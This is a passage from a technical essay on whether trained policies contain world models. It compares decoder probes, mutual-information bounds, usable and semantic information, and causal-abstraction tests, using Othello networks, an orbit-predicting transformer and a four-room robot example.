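| Black, white, empty | linear | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Black, white, empty | nonlinear | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
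| Mine, yours, empty | linear | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

The linear decoder's score of 0.74 on black and white is not good evidence that the model represents even a rough board, because guessing each disc's colour from who placed it would score higher. When the labels are "mine" and "yours" instead, the decoder clearly shows that the model's internals contain the effect of the colour changes.

Garg applied the same method to claims about language models. Other researchers had found the coordinates of places in the activations of Llama-2, a model from 2023. The spelling of a place's name alone predicts the coordinates of places around the world with an R² of 0.61, but the activations close 63% to 77% of the remaining gap for places in the world and in the US. This partly answers the doubt about geography that Li and colleagues raised. For locations within New York City, however, spelling gives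 0.33 and the activations give 0.22 or 0.36, depending on the size of the model, so the evidence for a map of the city disappears. Decoders that read a user's age, gender, education or social class scored between 94% and 98%, while the wording of the conversations alone gave 92% to 98%. The model may still have a picture of its user, but these conversations can't show whether it does.

The floor still depends on which summary we allow. On the black-and-white board it was 0.62 with only the move number and the position of the square, and 0.80 with the record of who placed what. Including guesses about some colour changes in the summary would raise it further.

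### Networks that predict well and learn the wrong thing

A decoder can show that a state is available without showing that the network treats it as the relevant fact when it has to learn something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test the latter. They give each state of a proposed world model a random label, 0 or 1, and train the network briefly on 100 labelled examples. Then they look at its answers on new inputs and repeat the exercise with 100 different labellings. If the network organizes its inputs by state, two inputs in the same state should get the same answer, and inputs in different states should often get different ones:

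R = Pr(same answer | same state), D = 1 − Pr(same answer | different states).

The test then rescales both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The result doesn't depend on how the state is coded, because the test checks only whether two states are the same. The codings "black and white" and "mine and yours" therefore give the same result, provided both record whose turn it is.

Vafa and colleagues' main example is a transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where the planets would go. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. In Newton's mechanics, a solar system's state consists of the masses and the relative positions and velocities. When the researchers trained the network further on simple functions of this state, it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

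They also trained the model to predict the force on a planet, and used a program to search for the formula that best described its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r². Across five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, including one proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The program recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of a simple method that looked up the two most similar true states.

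A planet's own mass barely affects its orbit, so the network may not be able to work out that mass from positions. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two true forces from each test system in the training data. The masses are constant within a system, so the other forces in that system varied only with distance. Vafa and colleagues also note that an earlier network recovered the law of gravitation, but its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it.

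The Othello results are harder to interpret.

| Transformer | Legal top predictions | R | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, trained to predict moves | 99.9% | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Othello, untrained | – | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Line of five positions, trained to predict moves | 100% | 0.483 | 0.677 |
| Line of five positions, untrained | – | 0.268 | 0.742 |

The Othello network tended to group boards that allow the same next moves, and training it to predict moves did not bring it closer to organizing its inputs by board. D was 0.458 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for pairs with different legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to reconstruct the board, the result was often wrong but had the same legal moves as the true board.

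But the untrained transformer scored at least as well on both measures, so they probably don't track knowledge of the board. The network trained to predict moves had evidently learned something useful about the board. On a direct test, deciding whether there are more black or white discs, it reached 95.6% accuracy after further training, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one.

The orbit result is the stronger one. It shows that a network can predict almost perfectly on one task and still not use the state that generates the data on another. A theorem that starts from good performance on a single prediction task therefore can't conclude that the policy has a world model of this demanding kind. But the test assesses a network together with a way of training it further, so it can't be applied to a policy that will never be trained again. It also requires the tester to propose a world model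 first.

### Decoding the four rooms

In the four-room example, A and C store X₁ and X₂ directly, and a linear decoder reads both perfectly. B stores a = X₁ and b = X₁ XOR X₂. A linear decoder still reads X₁ perfectly from B, but it gets X₂ right in at most three of the four rooms, or 75%, because X₂ is 1 exactly when a and b differ. The decoder answers 1 when w₁a + w₂b + c is positive. To be right when only one stored bit is 1, it needs w₁ + c > 0 and w₂ + c > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0. To be right when both bits are 0 or both are 1, it needs c ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + c ≤ 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c ≤ 0. No choice of w₁, w₂ and c satisfies all four conditions.

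As with "mine" and "yours", small changes in the question change the verdict on B. A small nonlinear decoder reads X₂ from B perfectly. So does a linear decoder if it is asked to name the room, with one score for each of the four. It can score each room by how many of the stored bits match the pair B stores for that room, and the right room always scores highest. If we instead describe the rooms by wing and diagonal (front left and back right are on one diagonal, the other two rooms on the other), a linear decoder is perfect for B but gets only 75% on the diagonal for A.

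D has no stored bits, only a chosen row. Suppose it marks the row by switching on one of four signals. A linear decoder then gets everything right by giving each signal its own weight. Testing on unseen cases changes the result:

| Policy | X₁, linear | X₂, linear | Room, linear | X₂ in a room left out of the fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 100% | right |
| B | 100% | 75% | 100% | wrong |
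| C | 100% | 100% | 100% | right |
| D | 100% | 100% | 100% | a guess |

For the last column, the decoder is a linear formula that gives X₂ exactly in three of the rooms. For A and C, the only such formula is X₂ itself, so it is also right in the fourth room. For B, it must fail in the fourth room, because no linear decoder is right in all four. For D, the fourth signal is never on in those three rooms, so the decoder has no weight for it.

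D passes the ordinary test only because its row is already the name of a route, and each route leads to one room. Anyone could read the room off the action, so D fails the "emergent" condition. Applied strictly, that condition also excludes A, B and C, because their routes reveal the room too. None of the four models meets the "learned" condition either, because the lamps show X₁ and X₂ directly. A model could meet both conditions only in a longer task, where it has to work out the goal from its observations and its next action doesn't reveal the goal. Even in such a task, a linear decoder could recover any property of the history from a lookup table with one signal per row, by giving each row its own weight. Only scoring on unseen histories would show that the model is a lookup table.

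### What the scores can settle

Decoders have practical advantages over the other notions discussed so far. They need only recordings and the true states. Nanda and colleagues found that their linear decoders settled after about 100,000 training examples. Decoders also give a separate score for each variable, so they can show that a policy contains a good model of bridges and a poor one of shops. Anyone can check the result by fitting the decoder again.

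The main theoretical defect of decoder tests is that their results depend on an arbitrary class of decoders. One reply is to choose the class based on the policy itself. The next layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums of the activations, so it can almost immediately use whatever a linear decoder can read. A small nonlinear decoder corresponds roughly to what one more layer could compute. For B, which applies an XOR before it chooses a route, the right class would include XOR. This is less arbitrary than "linear", but the class then varies between policies, and a theorem about all policies would need a rule for choosing it. Another reply is to make the class of decoders part of the measure, as theories of usable information do. Control tasks, floors and random networks help to interpret a score, but they don't determine which class is right.

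The other defect is that a decoder's score doesn't show whether the network uses the decoded information. C scores as well as A, although nothing reads the bits that C stores. The usual way to test for use is to change the internals and see how the output changes. Nanda and colleagues pushed the Othello network's activations along the direction that their decoder associated with "mine" or "yours" for one square, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors was 0.10, against 2.72 without the push. The board that the decoder finds therefore affects the predicted moves.

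Even so, the score can make the network's method look simpler than it is. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often settles on the right moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board becomes readable. This complicates the description in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), in which the network first updates the board and then uses it to find the legal moves. But altering the board in late positions still changed the predictions as expected, with 0.11 errors on average, so the network seems to use the board alongside some quicker method.

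## How much can mutual information establish?

A decoder's score depends on which decoders the tester allows. Information theory has a measure without this defect. The *mutual information* between two variables is the number of bits that knowing one of them gives about the other. For the environment's state X and the policy's memory M, it is

I(X; M) = H(X) − H(X | M),

where H(X) is the entropy of the state and H(X | M) is the entropy that remains, on average, for someone who knows what is in M. It is zero if the memory is unrelated to the state, and it can't exceed H(X).

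In the four-room example, the goal's location has an entropy of 2 bits. Policies A, B, C and D each store something that identifies the room exactly, so all four have 2 bits of mutual information with the location. A policy that remembered only X₁ would have 1 bit. The memory has to be measured as a whole, because the second bit in B's store, X₁ XOR X₂, gives no information about either X₁ or X₂ individually, but the two stored bits together identify the room.

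Unlike the exact definition, mutual information copes well with error. If the robot goes to the wrong room with probability e, a standard result called Fano's inequality implies that its route carries at least

2 − h(e) − e log₂ 3 bits

about the goal, where h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. A robot that is right 95% of the time therefore needs at least 1.63 bits. The number of bits doesn't settle how well a policy can do, though. A robot that remembers only the wing has 1 bit and finds the right room half the time. A robot with a blurred memory of the room, which is right 81% of the time and otherwise equally likely to be any of the other three, also has about 1 bit.

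### Knowing the state and knowing the environment

If the courier knows that the north bridge is open today, she has information about the present state of a known environment. Her knowledge of where the town's bridges are and how often the drawbridge keeper turns people back is information about which of many possible environments she is in. Researchers use mutual information to measure both kinds of information, which are easy to confuse.

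In the four-room example, the 2 bits are information about the present state. If an observer also doesn't know which route leads to which room and considers all 24 pairings equally likely, the rows of D's table give the observer log₂ 24, or about 4.6, bits of information about the building. This information is the same in every run, whatever the lamps show. A theorem about one of these quantities doesn't directly apply to the other.

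### What success implies about the present state

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, studied a policy that takes one action A when the environment is in state X, which leaves the environment in state X′. They measured success by how much the policy reduces entropy, ΔH = H(X) − H(X′). A *blind* policy is one whose action is independent of X. They proved that

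ΔH ≤ ΔH(best blind policy) + I(X; A),

where the first term on the right is the largest reduction that any blind policy achieves from any starting distribution. Each further bit of entropy reduction requires at least one bit of information about the state.

Their smallest example works like a lamp that is on or off with equal probability. The policy can flip the switch or leave it alone. A policy that can't see the lamp can't reduce the entropy of the lamp's state, because the lamp is equally likely to be on or off whether or not the policy flips the switch. A policy that sees the lamp can make sure it ends up off, which removes 1 bit of entropy using 1 bit of information.

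In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd (2004) add a faulty sensor. If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, the policy leaves the lamp on 10% of the time. When the lamp starts on half the time, the policy removes 1 − h(0.1) = 0.53 bits of entropy, and its action carries 0.53 bits about the lamp. When the lamp starts on only 20% of the time, the policy removes 0.25 bits, although its action carries 0.36. The inequality holds in both cases, but it is tight only in the first.

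The proof takes a few lines. Consider only the occasions on which the policy takes some particular action a. On those occasions it does the same as a blind policy that always takes a, except that the states now follow the distribution p(x | a). No blind policy removes more than the stated maximum from any distribution, so

H(X′ | a) ≥ H(X | a) − ΔH(best blind policy).

Averaging over actions and using H(X′) ≥ H(X′ | A) gives the theorem. The maximum has to cover every starting distribution because p(x | a) can be very different from p(x).

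The blind term stops us from crediting a policy with what the environment does anyway. Earplugs reduce noise without any information about it, whereas noise-cancelling headphones have to track the incoming sound to produce its inverse. The blind term is negative in some environments, such as the chaotic systems Touchette and Lloyd discuss, where small differences grow by a factor of 2^λ at each step. To hold such a system steady, a controller has to gather at least λ bits per step.

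Unlike the results about minimal memories, this theorem doesn't assume that the policy is optimal. But it can greatly underestimate how much information the policy has. Suppose a computer picks one of the 32 five-digit binary strings at random, and a policy submits a guess. A correct guess resets the string to 00000, and a wrong one leaves it unchanged. A policy that sees the first four digits and always guesses 1 for the last reduces the entropy by 2.17 bits, from 5 to 2.83. A policy that sees no digits can reduce the entropy by at most 1 bit, whatever the starting distribution. It does so if the string is equally likely to be 00000 or 11111 and it always guesses 11111. The theorem therefore certifies only 2.17 − 1 = 1.17 bits of information, although the first policy has 4. Testing that policy only on strings that end in 1 raises the certified amount to 3 bits.

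The converse is also false. A policy that sees all five digits and submits the opposite of each has 5 bits of information about the string but never changes it.

### Steering toward a goal

Entropy reduction is a poor measure of whether a policy reaches its goal. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a courier must go out with an umbrella when it rains and without one when it doesn't. She can also stay at home, which counts as failure. If she always goes out correctly equipped, her outcome is certain, so she has removed 1 bit of uncertainty. A blind policy of always staying at home also makes the outcome certain, because she always fails. The blind term in Touchette and Lloyd's inequality is therefore 1 bit, and the inequality allows the successful courier to have no information about the weather.

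Replacing entropy with expected utility in the same inequality doesn't help. The blind term allows any starting distribution, so a blind policy can be evaluated on the most favorable weather with the best action for it, and no policy that sees the weather can get higher expected utility.

A generalization from 2026 keeps the real distribution of the weather and sets a *goal distribution* G over outcomes. The loss L of a policy is the average over days of

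Σ G(y) log₂( G(y) / P(y) ), summed over outcomes y,

where P(y) is the probability of outcome y under the policy in that day's weather. This quantity, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is zero if the policy produces exactly the intended distribution. The goal distribution may also be spread out. A poker player, for example, may need to raise, call and fold with certain probabilities so that opponents can't predict the move, and a policy that reduced the entropy of those choices would lose money.

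In the umbrella case, the goal is to be outside and properly dressed with probability 1, so the loss is log₂ of 1 divided by the chance of success. The best blind policy tosses a coin for the umbrella, and its loss is 1 bit. The theorem states that

I(X; A) ≥ L(best blind policy) − L − a correction of the order of √L.

For a courier who never fails, L is zero and the theorem certifies 1 bit, which is exactly the mutual information between the weather and her choice. The proof for this case compares her with a courier who takes the umbrella equally often but regardless of the weather. The two couriers' outcomes can't differ by more than their choices do, and their choices differ by I(X; A) bits. The second courier is blind to the weather, so her loss is at least that of the best blind policy.

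Without the correction, the theorem would be false. A courier who dresses correctly 99% of the time has a loss of 0.014 bits, so the theorem would require her to have 0.986 bits of information, but she has only 0.919. The theorem also holds when the baseline sees part of the state. In the four-room example, a robot that sees only the first lamp has a loss of at least 1 bit, so a robot that always succeeds must have at least 1 bit of information about the second lamp.

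A small amount of information about the state can make a policy extremely powerful, and the policy may know little else about its surroundings. Suppose the state includes a 50-bit password to a machine that will carry out any instruction of up to a million bits. A user who doesn't know the password has an expected control over the outcome of about a billionth of a bit, while a user who knows it controls a million bits.

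### What an optimal policy reveals about its environment

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider information about which environment a policy is in. Their environments have n states, m actions and fixed transition probabilities. The policy sees the exact state and always takes the same action in a given state. Each state has a reward, and the rewards are not all equal. The goal is to maximize total reward over a fixed period, long-run average reward, or a total that gives later rewards less weight.

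An observer knows the rewards but considers all possible transition probabilities equally likely. The observer then learns which policy is optimal. Harwood and colleagues prove that this gives

I(E; π) = n log₂ m bits

about the environment E, whatever the rewards are.

In the smallest case, a town has two places, home and market, and only the market has a reward. A courier can ride or walk in each place. Let p and q be the probabilities that riding and walking from home take her to the market. Each pair (p, q) is a point in a unit square. Riding is better on one side of the diagonal, and walking is better on the other. The two triangles have the same area, so learning which action is better gives 1 bit. Her choice at the market also gives 1 bit, so her whole policy gives 2 bits. From it we can learn only which probability is larger in each place. Richens and colleagues' *myopic* agents are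 similar, since their choices don't reveal the size of any transition probability.

The general proof extends this picture to the space of all environments. There are mⁿ policies, and each has a region of environments in which it is optimal. For any two policies, swapping the effects of their chosen actions in every state where they differ turns each environment in which one policy is optimal into an environment in which the other is. The swap only exchanges coordinates, so it preserves volume, and all the regions therefore have the same volume.

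The regions must also not overlap, except on boundaries with no volume. Harwood and colleagues show that the difference between the values of two policies is a *real analytic* function of the transition probabilities, meaning that it equals a power series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. They then construct an environment in which one of the two policies does better, so the difference is not zero everywhere. Almost every environment therefore has exactly one optimal policy, and learning which one it is narrows the possibilities to one of mⁿ equal regions, which gives log₂ mⁿ = n log₂ m bits.

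For the size of environment that Richens and colleagues used, with 20 states and 5 actions, this is 20 × 2.32, or about 46 bits. Describing the environment takes nm(n − 1) = 1,900 free transition probabilities, and one independent yes-or-no fact about each would come to 1,900 bits. One reward function thus reveals very little about the environment, whereas the many long goals that Richens and colleagues used can reveal every probability to within a small error.

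Forty-six bits is also the most that such a policy could reveal. Harwood and colleagues show that for any prior over environments, learning an optimal policy that makes n choices among m actions gives at most n log₂ m bits on average, and here n is 20 and m is 5. The average reaches this maximum if the prior treats all actions alike. An observer who already knew that riding is nearly always better would learn much less from seeing the courier ride.

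The bits in the theorem measure a relation between environments and policies, not a property of any one policy. If someone filled in the 20 choices by rolling dice and happened to hit on the optimal ones, the table would be the same as a careful planner's. The observer can learn about the environment from the table only after being told that it is optimal. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about how a policy stores the information. Every policy they consider could be a lookup table, which for 20 states and 5 actions would fit into six bytes.

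### Why nearly optimal policies are harder

The proof depends on exact optimality because the regions overlap without it. Suppose the courier at home may choose any action whose chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best. Both actions are then acceptable in a band of area δ around the diagonal. Her choice carries the fewest bits, 1 − δ, if she tosses a coin whenever both are acceptable. With δ = 0.1, it still carries 0.9 bits.

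This loss seems mild only in small environments. If all transition probabilities are equally likely, each action scatters the agent over all the states, and with many states the actions become almost equally good. With 20 states, rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 5 actions, a policy that takes the same action everywhere earns about 0.50 per step, while the best policy earns about 0.57. The constant policy has no information about the environment, yet it falls only about 13% short. With 1,000 states, the shortfall is about 2%, so a theorem about all policies within 5% of the best could not guarantee even one bit unless it used a prior that favours environments in which actions matter.

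In the July 2026 version, Harwood and colleagues leave open whether one can bound the information in terms of δ. They also leave open the cases of random policies, policies with memory and hidden states. Their result doesn't cover goals that prescribe actions as well as states, such as the examiner's questions about the drawbridge.

### What the measure ignores

Reversibly scrambling the memory does not change mutual information. This seems right for A and B, which differ by one XOR, but it also holds for any reversible code, however hard it is to decode. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted encrypted messages. These have high mutual information with the enemy's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, even if the people who intercepted them cannot.

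Computation also can't add mutual information. For any function t, t(X) carries no more information about another variable than X does (the *data processing inequality*). The raw log of everything a policy has observed therefore carries at least as much information about the world as any model the policy builds from that log. A courier who works out from the queues that the bridge is probably shut gains no mutual information, and she loses some if she then forgets the queues.

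Policy C shows a different problem: its stored bits carry 2 bits of information about the goal, but nothing reads them. Measuring the information in the actions, as Touchette and Lloyd do, avoids counting this unused information. But C's route also carries 2 bits about the goal, and the measurement doesn't show whether they came through a model or through the separate connection from the lamps to the motors.

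If mutual information is applied loosely, the conjecture about agent structure becomes nearly trivial again, because any reliable success requires some information about the environment. When Garrabrant posed the question in 2019, one suggestion was that a world model might be something with high "logical mutual information" with the environment. Garrabrant didn't define the phrase, but it presumably extends the idea from random variables to facts that are fixed but hard to work out, such as the output of a long calculation. One person, who counted even bacteria as behaving like agents, replied that the claim was "almost trivial". The information could be in a bacterium's inherited design or a giant lookup table, so its presence does not imply any particular architecture.

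### Counting what a limited reader can use

Xu and colleagues repair the measure by limiting the reader. They choose a *predictive family* V, a set of functions that turn what the reader sees into probabilities. The reader may always ignore the input. Let H_V(Y | M) be the smallest average value of log₂(1/p), where p is the probability that a function in V gives to the true value of Y after seeing M, and let H_V(Y) be the same without M. The *usable information* is

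I_V(M → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | M).

This quantity is ordinary mutual information if V contains every function. If V contains only linear predictions with a Gaussian distribution of fixed variance, it is the variance of Y multiplied by R², the usual score of a linear decoder.

For policy B, let Y be X₂ and let V contain the linear decoders that turn a weighted sum of the stored bits into a probability. The best of these decoders outputs 1/2 in every room, so the usable information is zero. Usable information is a stricter measure than accuracy here, since a linear decoder can reach 75% accuracy. If V also contains functions that apply an XOR, B has 1 bit of usable information, the same as A.

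Computation can create usable information. Decrypting a message makes it easier to predict things from it, and B's XOR raises the information that a linear reader can use about X₂ from 0 to 1 bit. By this measure, a courier who works out the state of the bridge can score higher than her own log. Usable information can also differ by direction. If a function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, its input gives a limited reader much more usable information about its output than the output gives about the input.

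Usable information is also easier to measure than mutual information. One common estimator of mutual information can't exceed log₂ N bits on a batch of N examples, which is 10 bits for 1,024 examples. Xu and colleagues prove error bounds for estimates of usable information, and these bounds typically shrink as one over the square root of the number of examples if V isn't too complex. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also describes a conditional version, which measures the information a reader can use beyond what another variable provides. If that variable is a summary of the input, the conditional version serves the same purpose as Garg's floor, but is measured in bits.

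Choosing V amounts to choosing a class of decoders, so it is just as open to dispute. Measuring usable information also still gives C credit for stored bits that anyone can read but the policy ignores.

### Counting what matters to the system

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, count only the information that a system needs to keep existing. They scramble the correlations between the system and its environment, let both run for some time, and compare the system's *viability* with what it would have been without the scrambling. Viability is their measure of how well the system persists, defined as the negative of the entropy of its state.

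Swapping rocks between fields doesn't make them more likely to crumble within a year, so a rock's correlations with its field have almost no value to it. Moving a hurricane to another stretch of warm ocean makes little difference over an hour. But if a bird that has hidden food is moved to a random part of the forest, it can't find the food and is more likely to die within the year. Information can even have negative value, as it does for a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it.

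Some ways of scrambling preserve more information than others. The amount of *semantic information* is the smallest amount that a scrambling can preserve without lowering viability, and the rest is "meaningless bits". Kolchinsky and Wolpert also distinguish information the system has stored at the start, like the bird's memory, from information it gathers later.

We can apply this to the four rooms by replacing viability with the chance of reaching the goal and scrambling only what each policy stores.

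| Policy | Mutual information with the room | Usable by a linear decoder about X₂ | Semantic information in the store |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| B | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| C | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| D | 2 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits |

If we give A, B or D a random store from another run, its success rate falls from 100% to 25%, while C still always succeeds. Semantic information therefore treats A and B alike and excludes C's unused record, as we would want. It doesn't distinguish D from A, because D's robot needs the number of its row as much as A's robot needs its two bits.

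Replacing viability with success is a substantive change. Kolchinsky and Wolpert object to measures based on goals that someone else assigns, because the information is then meaningful to the scientist but perhaps not to the system. But most trained networks do nothing to keep themselves in existence, so a theorem about them would have to use an assigned goal.

The result also depends on the period, the starting distribution and the boundary between system and environment. On a day without parcels for the far bank, scrambling everything the courier knows about the north bridge does not hurt her performance, so all of that knowledge counts as meaningless. Over a month, the same knowledge would count as meaningful. If she has also written it in a notebook, scrambling her memory alone may never hurt her performance, even though she consults her memory every day.

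## Must the policy's computation match that of an ideal agent?

Scrambling a policy's memory shows whether the policy needs what it has stored, but not whether it uses that information as an agent uses a belief. A robot may get lost just because the scrambling broke something. *Causal abstraction* is a stricter notion of containment. It requires that changing one part of the policy's internals makes the policy act as an idealized agent would after the corresponding change to the agent's beliefs, goal or plan.

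### The idealized courier

We can write an idealized agent as a small *causal model*, which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. For the courier, it might look like this:

| Variable | Example value | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Observation O | a long queue of cars | the world |
| Goal G | an address on the far bank | the parcel |
| Belief B | the bridge is shut | O |
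| Plan P | the detour | B and G |
| Action A | turn left at the church | P |

An *intervention* sets a variable to some value and leaves the other rules unchanged. Suppose the courier has seen an open bridge and has a parcel for the far bank. If we set B to "shut", the rules make her take the detour, whatever she saw.

No part of a brain or a trained network is labelled B, so a tester needs an *alignment map*, which assigns some of the internals to each variable and specifies which patterns in them stand for which values. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) shows that any such map amounts to three steps. The map ignores some internals, such as the neurons that control the courier's breathing. It merges the rest into one group per variable, then collapses each group's many patterns into a few values, such as "open" and "shut".

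Testers usually copy internal values from another run, because values set by hand may form patterns that the policy never produces. In an *interchange intervention*, the policy handles one situation, the *base*, while the internals aligned with some variable take the values they had in another situation, the *source*. The tester makes the same swap in the idealized agent to predict the policy's behavior.

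Suppose that in the base run the bridge is open and the parcel is for the far bank. In the source run, the bridge is shut and the parcel is for a bakery on the near bank.

| Taken from the source run | Predicted route |
|---|---|
| nothing | over the bridge to the far bank |
| belief | the detour to the far bank |
| goal | straight to the bakery |
| belief and goal | straight to the bakery |

The detour is the most informative prediction, because the courier took it in neither run. If she takes it after the swap, she isn't just repeating what she did in the source run. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the policy does what the idealized agent would do.

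### The exact condition

Let L be the policy, described in full detail as a causal model, and let H be the idealized agent. L(u, i) is the state that L reaches on input u under intervention i, and H(u, j) is the same for H. The alignment map supplies a function τ from states of L to states of H, and a function ω from interventions on L to interventions on H. H is an exact abstraction of L if

τ(L(u, i)) = H(u, ω(i)) for every input u and every allowed intervention i.

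Beckers and Halpern (2018) worked out several conditions of this kind in *Abstracting Causal Models*. Like the exact definition of containment, these conditions compare two procedures. We can intervene on the policy and then translate the result, or translate the intervention and then apply it to the idealized agent.

The function τ also determines ω. An intervention on the policy counts as "set B to shut" only if τ maps the states the intervention leaves possible exactly onto the states of H in which B is "shut". The condition covers only "allowed" interventions because some changes to the policy, such as changing half of the neurons that encode the bridge, usually correspond to no intervention on H.

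One variable may be spread over several neurons. In an example by Geiger and colleagues, two bits X₁ and X₂ determine two activations Y₁ and Y₂, which are the coordinates of (X₁, X₂) after the axes are rotated by 20°. The network computes 1.28Y₁ + 0.60Y₂, which equals X₁ + X₂, and outputs 1 if the total is 2 and 0 otherwise. Suppose the bits are 0 and 1 in the base run and 1 and 1 in the source run. Copying X₁ from the source run into the base run should make both bits 1, so the output should be 1. But copying Y₁ gives a total of about 2.2 and an output of 0. If we instead rotate the axes back, copy the coordinate that represents X₁ and rotate the axes again, the total is exactly 2 and the output is 1.

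For networks, the alignment map therefore often includes a reversible function φ that turns a layer's activations into new coordinates. The tester applies φ, replaces the values of some coordinates and applies the inverse of φ. Unlike a decoder, which only has to read a variable off the internals, an alignment map must also write a new value back.

### Swapping memories in the four rooms

In the four-room example, the robot's goal is always to reach the room that the lamps indicate. The idealized robot therefore needs only a belief (X₁, X₂), a plan and an action. We draw the base and source rooms independently at random and swap all or part of what each policy stores.

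| Policy and alignment | Both bits from one source | One bit from a source | Each bit from a different source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, one stored bit for each room bit | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B, one stored bit for each room bit | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| B, with a map that undoes the XOR | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| C, one stored bit for each room bit | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| D, with a map from row numbers to bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |

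When we swap the whole store, the prediction is the source room, but C's robot doesn't use its store and goes to the base room. The two rooms are the same a quarter of the time.

B fails if the tester treats its second stored bit as X₂. Suppose the base room is (0, 0) and the source room is (1, 1). B stores (0, 0) in the base run and (1, 0) in the source run, so swapping the second stored bit changes nothing. The robot still goes to (0, 0), but the idealized robot would go to (0, 1). The swap works only if X₁ is the same in both runs, which is half the time. If the alignment map instead applies an XOR to recover X₂, swaps it and applies the XOR again, B scores 100%.

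C scores as well as B in the middle column because, when the tester swaps only one bit, the idealized robot still picks the base room half the time, and a policy that ignores the swap is right in those cases. Scores are therefore hard to interpret without the score for a swap that has no effect. The tester could also count only the swaps that should change the room, in which case C would score 0% in every column.

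The scores also depend on which internal signals the tester aligns with the belief. C scores 100% if we use the signals on its separate connection from the lamps to the motors. The 25% score shows that C's store doesn't guide the robot, but it doesn't rule out another internal state that does.

D has no floor plan, but it passes because the number of the chosen row identifies the room and determines the route. To separate D from A, we could add to the idealized robot a variable F that records which door leads to which wing. Reversing F would change the routes to all four rooms. To match this, A would need one change to its floor plan, whereas D would need changes in all four rows. Interchange interventions can't test this unless the floor plan differs between runs, because they only copy values that occur in some run. For the same reason, they can't test a transition model that a network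 holds in its weights, which stay fixed after training. So a perfect score on the activations can support the claim that a policy represents the present state without showing whether it has a transition model.

### How much error, and averaged over what?

Beckers and Halpern observed that mappings between levels of description are only approximately correct in most real-life settings. A climate model with a few wind and temperature states, for instance, can describe El Niño usefully without matching the detailed maps of the Pacific. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, therefore introduce a distance d between states of H. H approximates L to within ε if, for the worst choice of input u and allowed intervention i,

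d( τ(L(u, i)), H(u, ω(i)) ) ≤ ε.

They also define versions that average over inputs but still use the worst intervention. Suppose a fault makes A ignore its store and follow the lamps directly whenever both lamps are on. Let d be 1 if the robot goes to the wrong room and 0 otherwise, and let each intervention replace the whole store.

| How we summarize the error | ε for the faulty A |
|---|---|
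| worst input and worst intervention | 1 |
| average over inputs, worst intervention | 0.25 |
| average over inputs and interventions | 0.19 |

With this distance, the worst-case error can only be 0 or 1, so the worst-case version is as strict as requiring an exact match. A trained network that follows the idealized agent on all but one swap in a million would fail it.

A further version in Beckers and colleagues averages over the ways of carrying out an intervention, weighting each by how likely it is, and then takes the worst case over the interventions on the idealized agent. Someone could in principle bring a room to an average of 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan almost never does this. Likewise, many patterns of activation may stand for "the bridge is shut", and some of them never occur. Another version, for people who care only about serious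 mistakes, measures the probability that the error is at least some threshold β.

Geiger and colleagues let the tester choose a distance measure, a probability distribution over interventions, and a summary such as the mean. Their example is a program that adds whole numbers, together with a simpler model that adds only multiples of ten. For 17 and 25, rounded down to 10 and 20, the simpler model gives 30, but the true sum, 42, rounds down to 40. The error is 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, which they do for 45 of the 100 possible pairs. If all pairs are equally likely, the average error is 4.5, the worst error is 10, and the simpler model is right 55% of the time.

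Interchange intervention accuracy uses "right or wrong" as the distance and averages over randomly drawn base and source runs. Its value depends heavily on how the tester draws them. If both lamps are on in 90% of runs, the faulty A, which ignores its store 90% of the time, still scores 91%, because most swaps replace "both on" with "both on". C scores 81% on the same runs.

Two networks can have almost identical activations and opposite beliefs. Suppose an activation above 0.5 stands for "open" and one below 0.5 stands for "shut". Networks with activations of 0.49 and 0.51 then disagree about whether the door is open. Beckers and colleagues prove that if an idealized agent H is an exact abstraction of a network L, and L′ differs from L by at most α, then H approximates L′ to within kα, where k is the largest ratio of a difference in H's variables to the difference in the internals that causes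 it. The two networks above give a ratio of 50 if we count opposite beliefs as a distance of 1, and in general k has no upper limit. So if we count something as an agent when it is close enough to an ideal one, as Dovetail proposes, we have to measure closeness in beliefs and plans rather than in raw activations.

Beckers and colleagues also prove that if each variable has a separate group of internals, any approximate match becomes exact after a suitable change to the policy's rules. We can then describe the policy as an exact implementation with faults, which gives meaning to the idea that its beliefs can be wrong. The change to the policy may be large, however, and changing the idealized agent's rules to fit the policy instead is not always possible.

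### Causal world models

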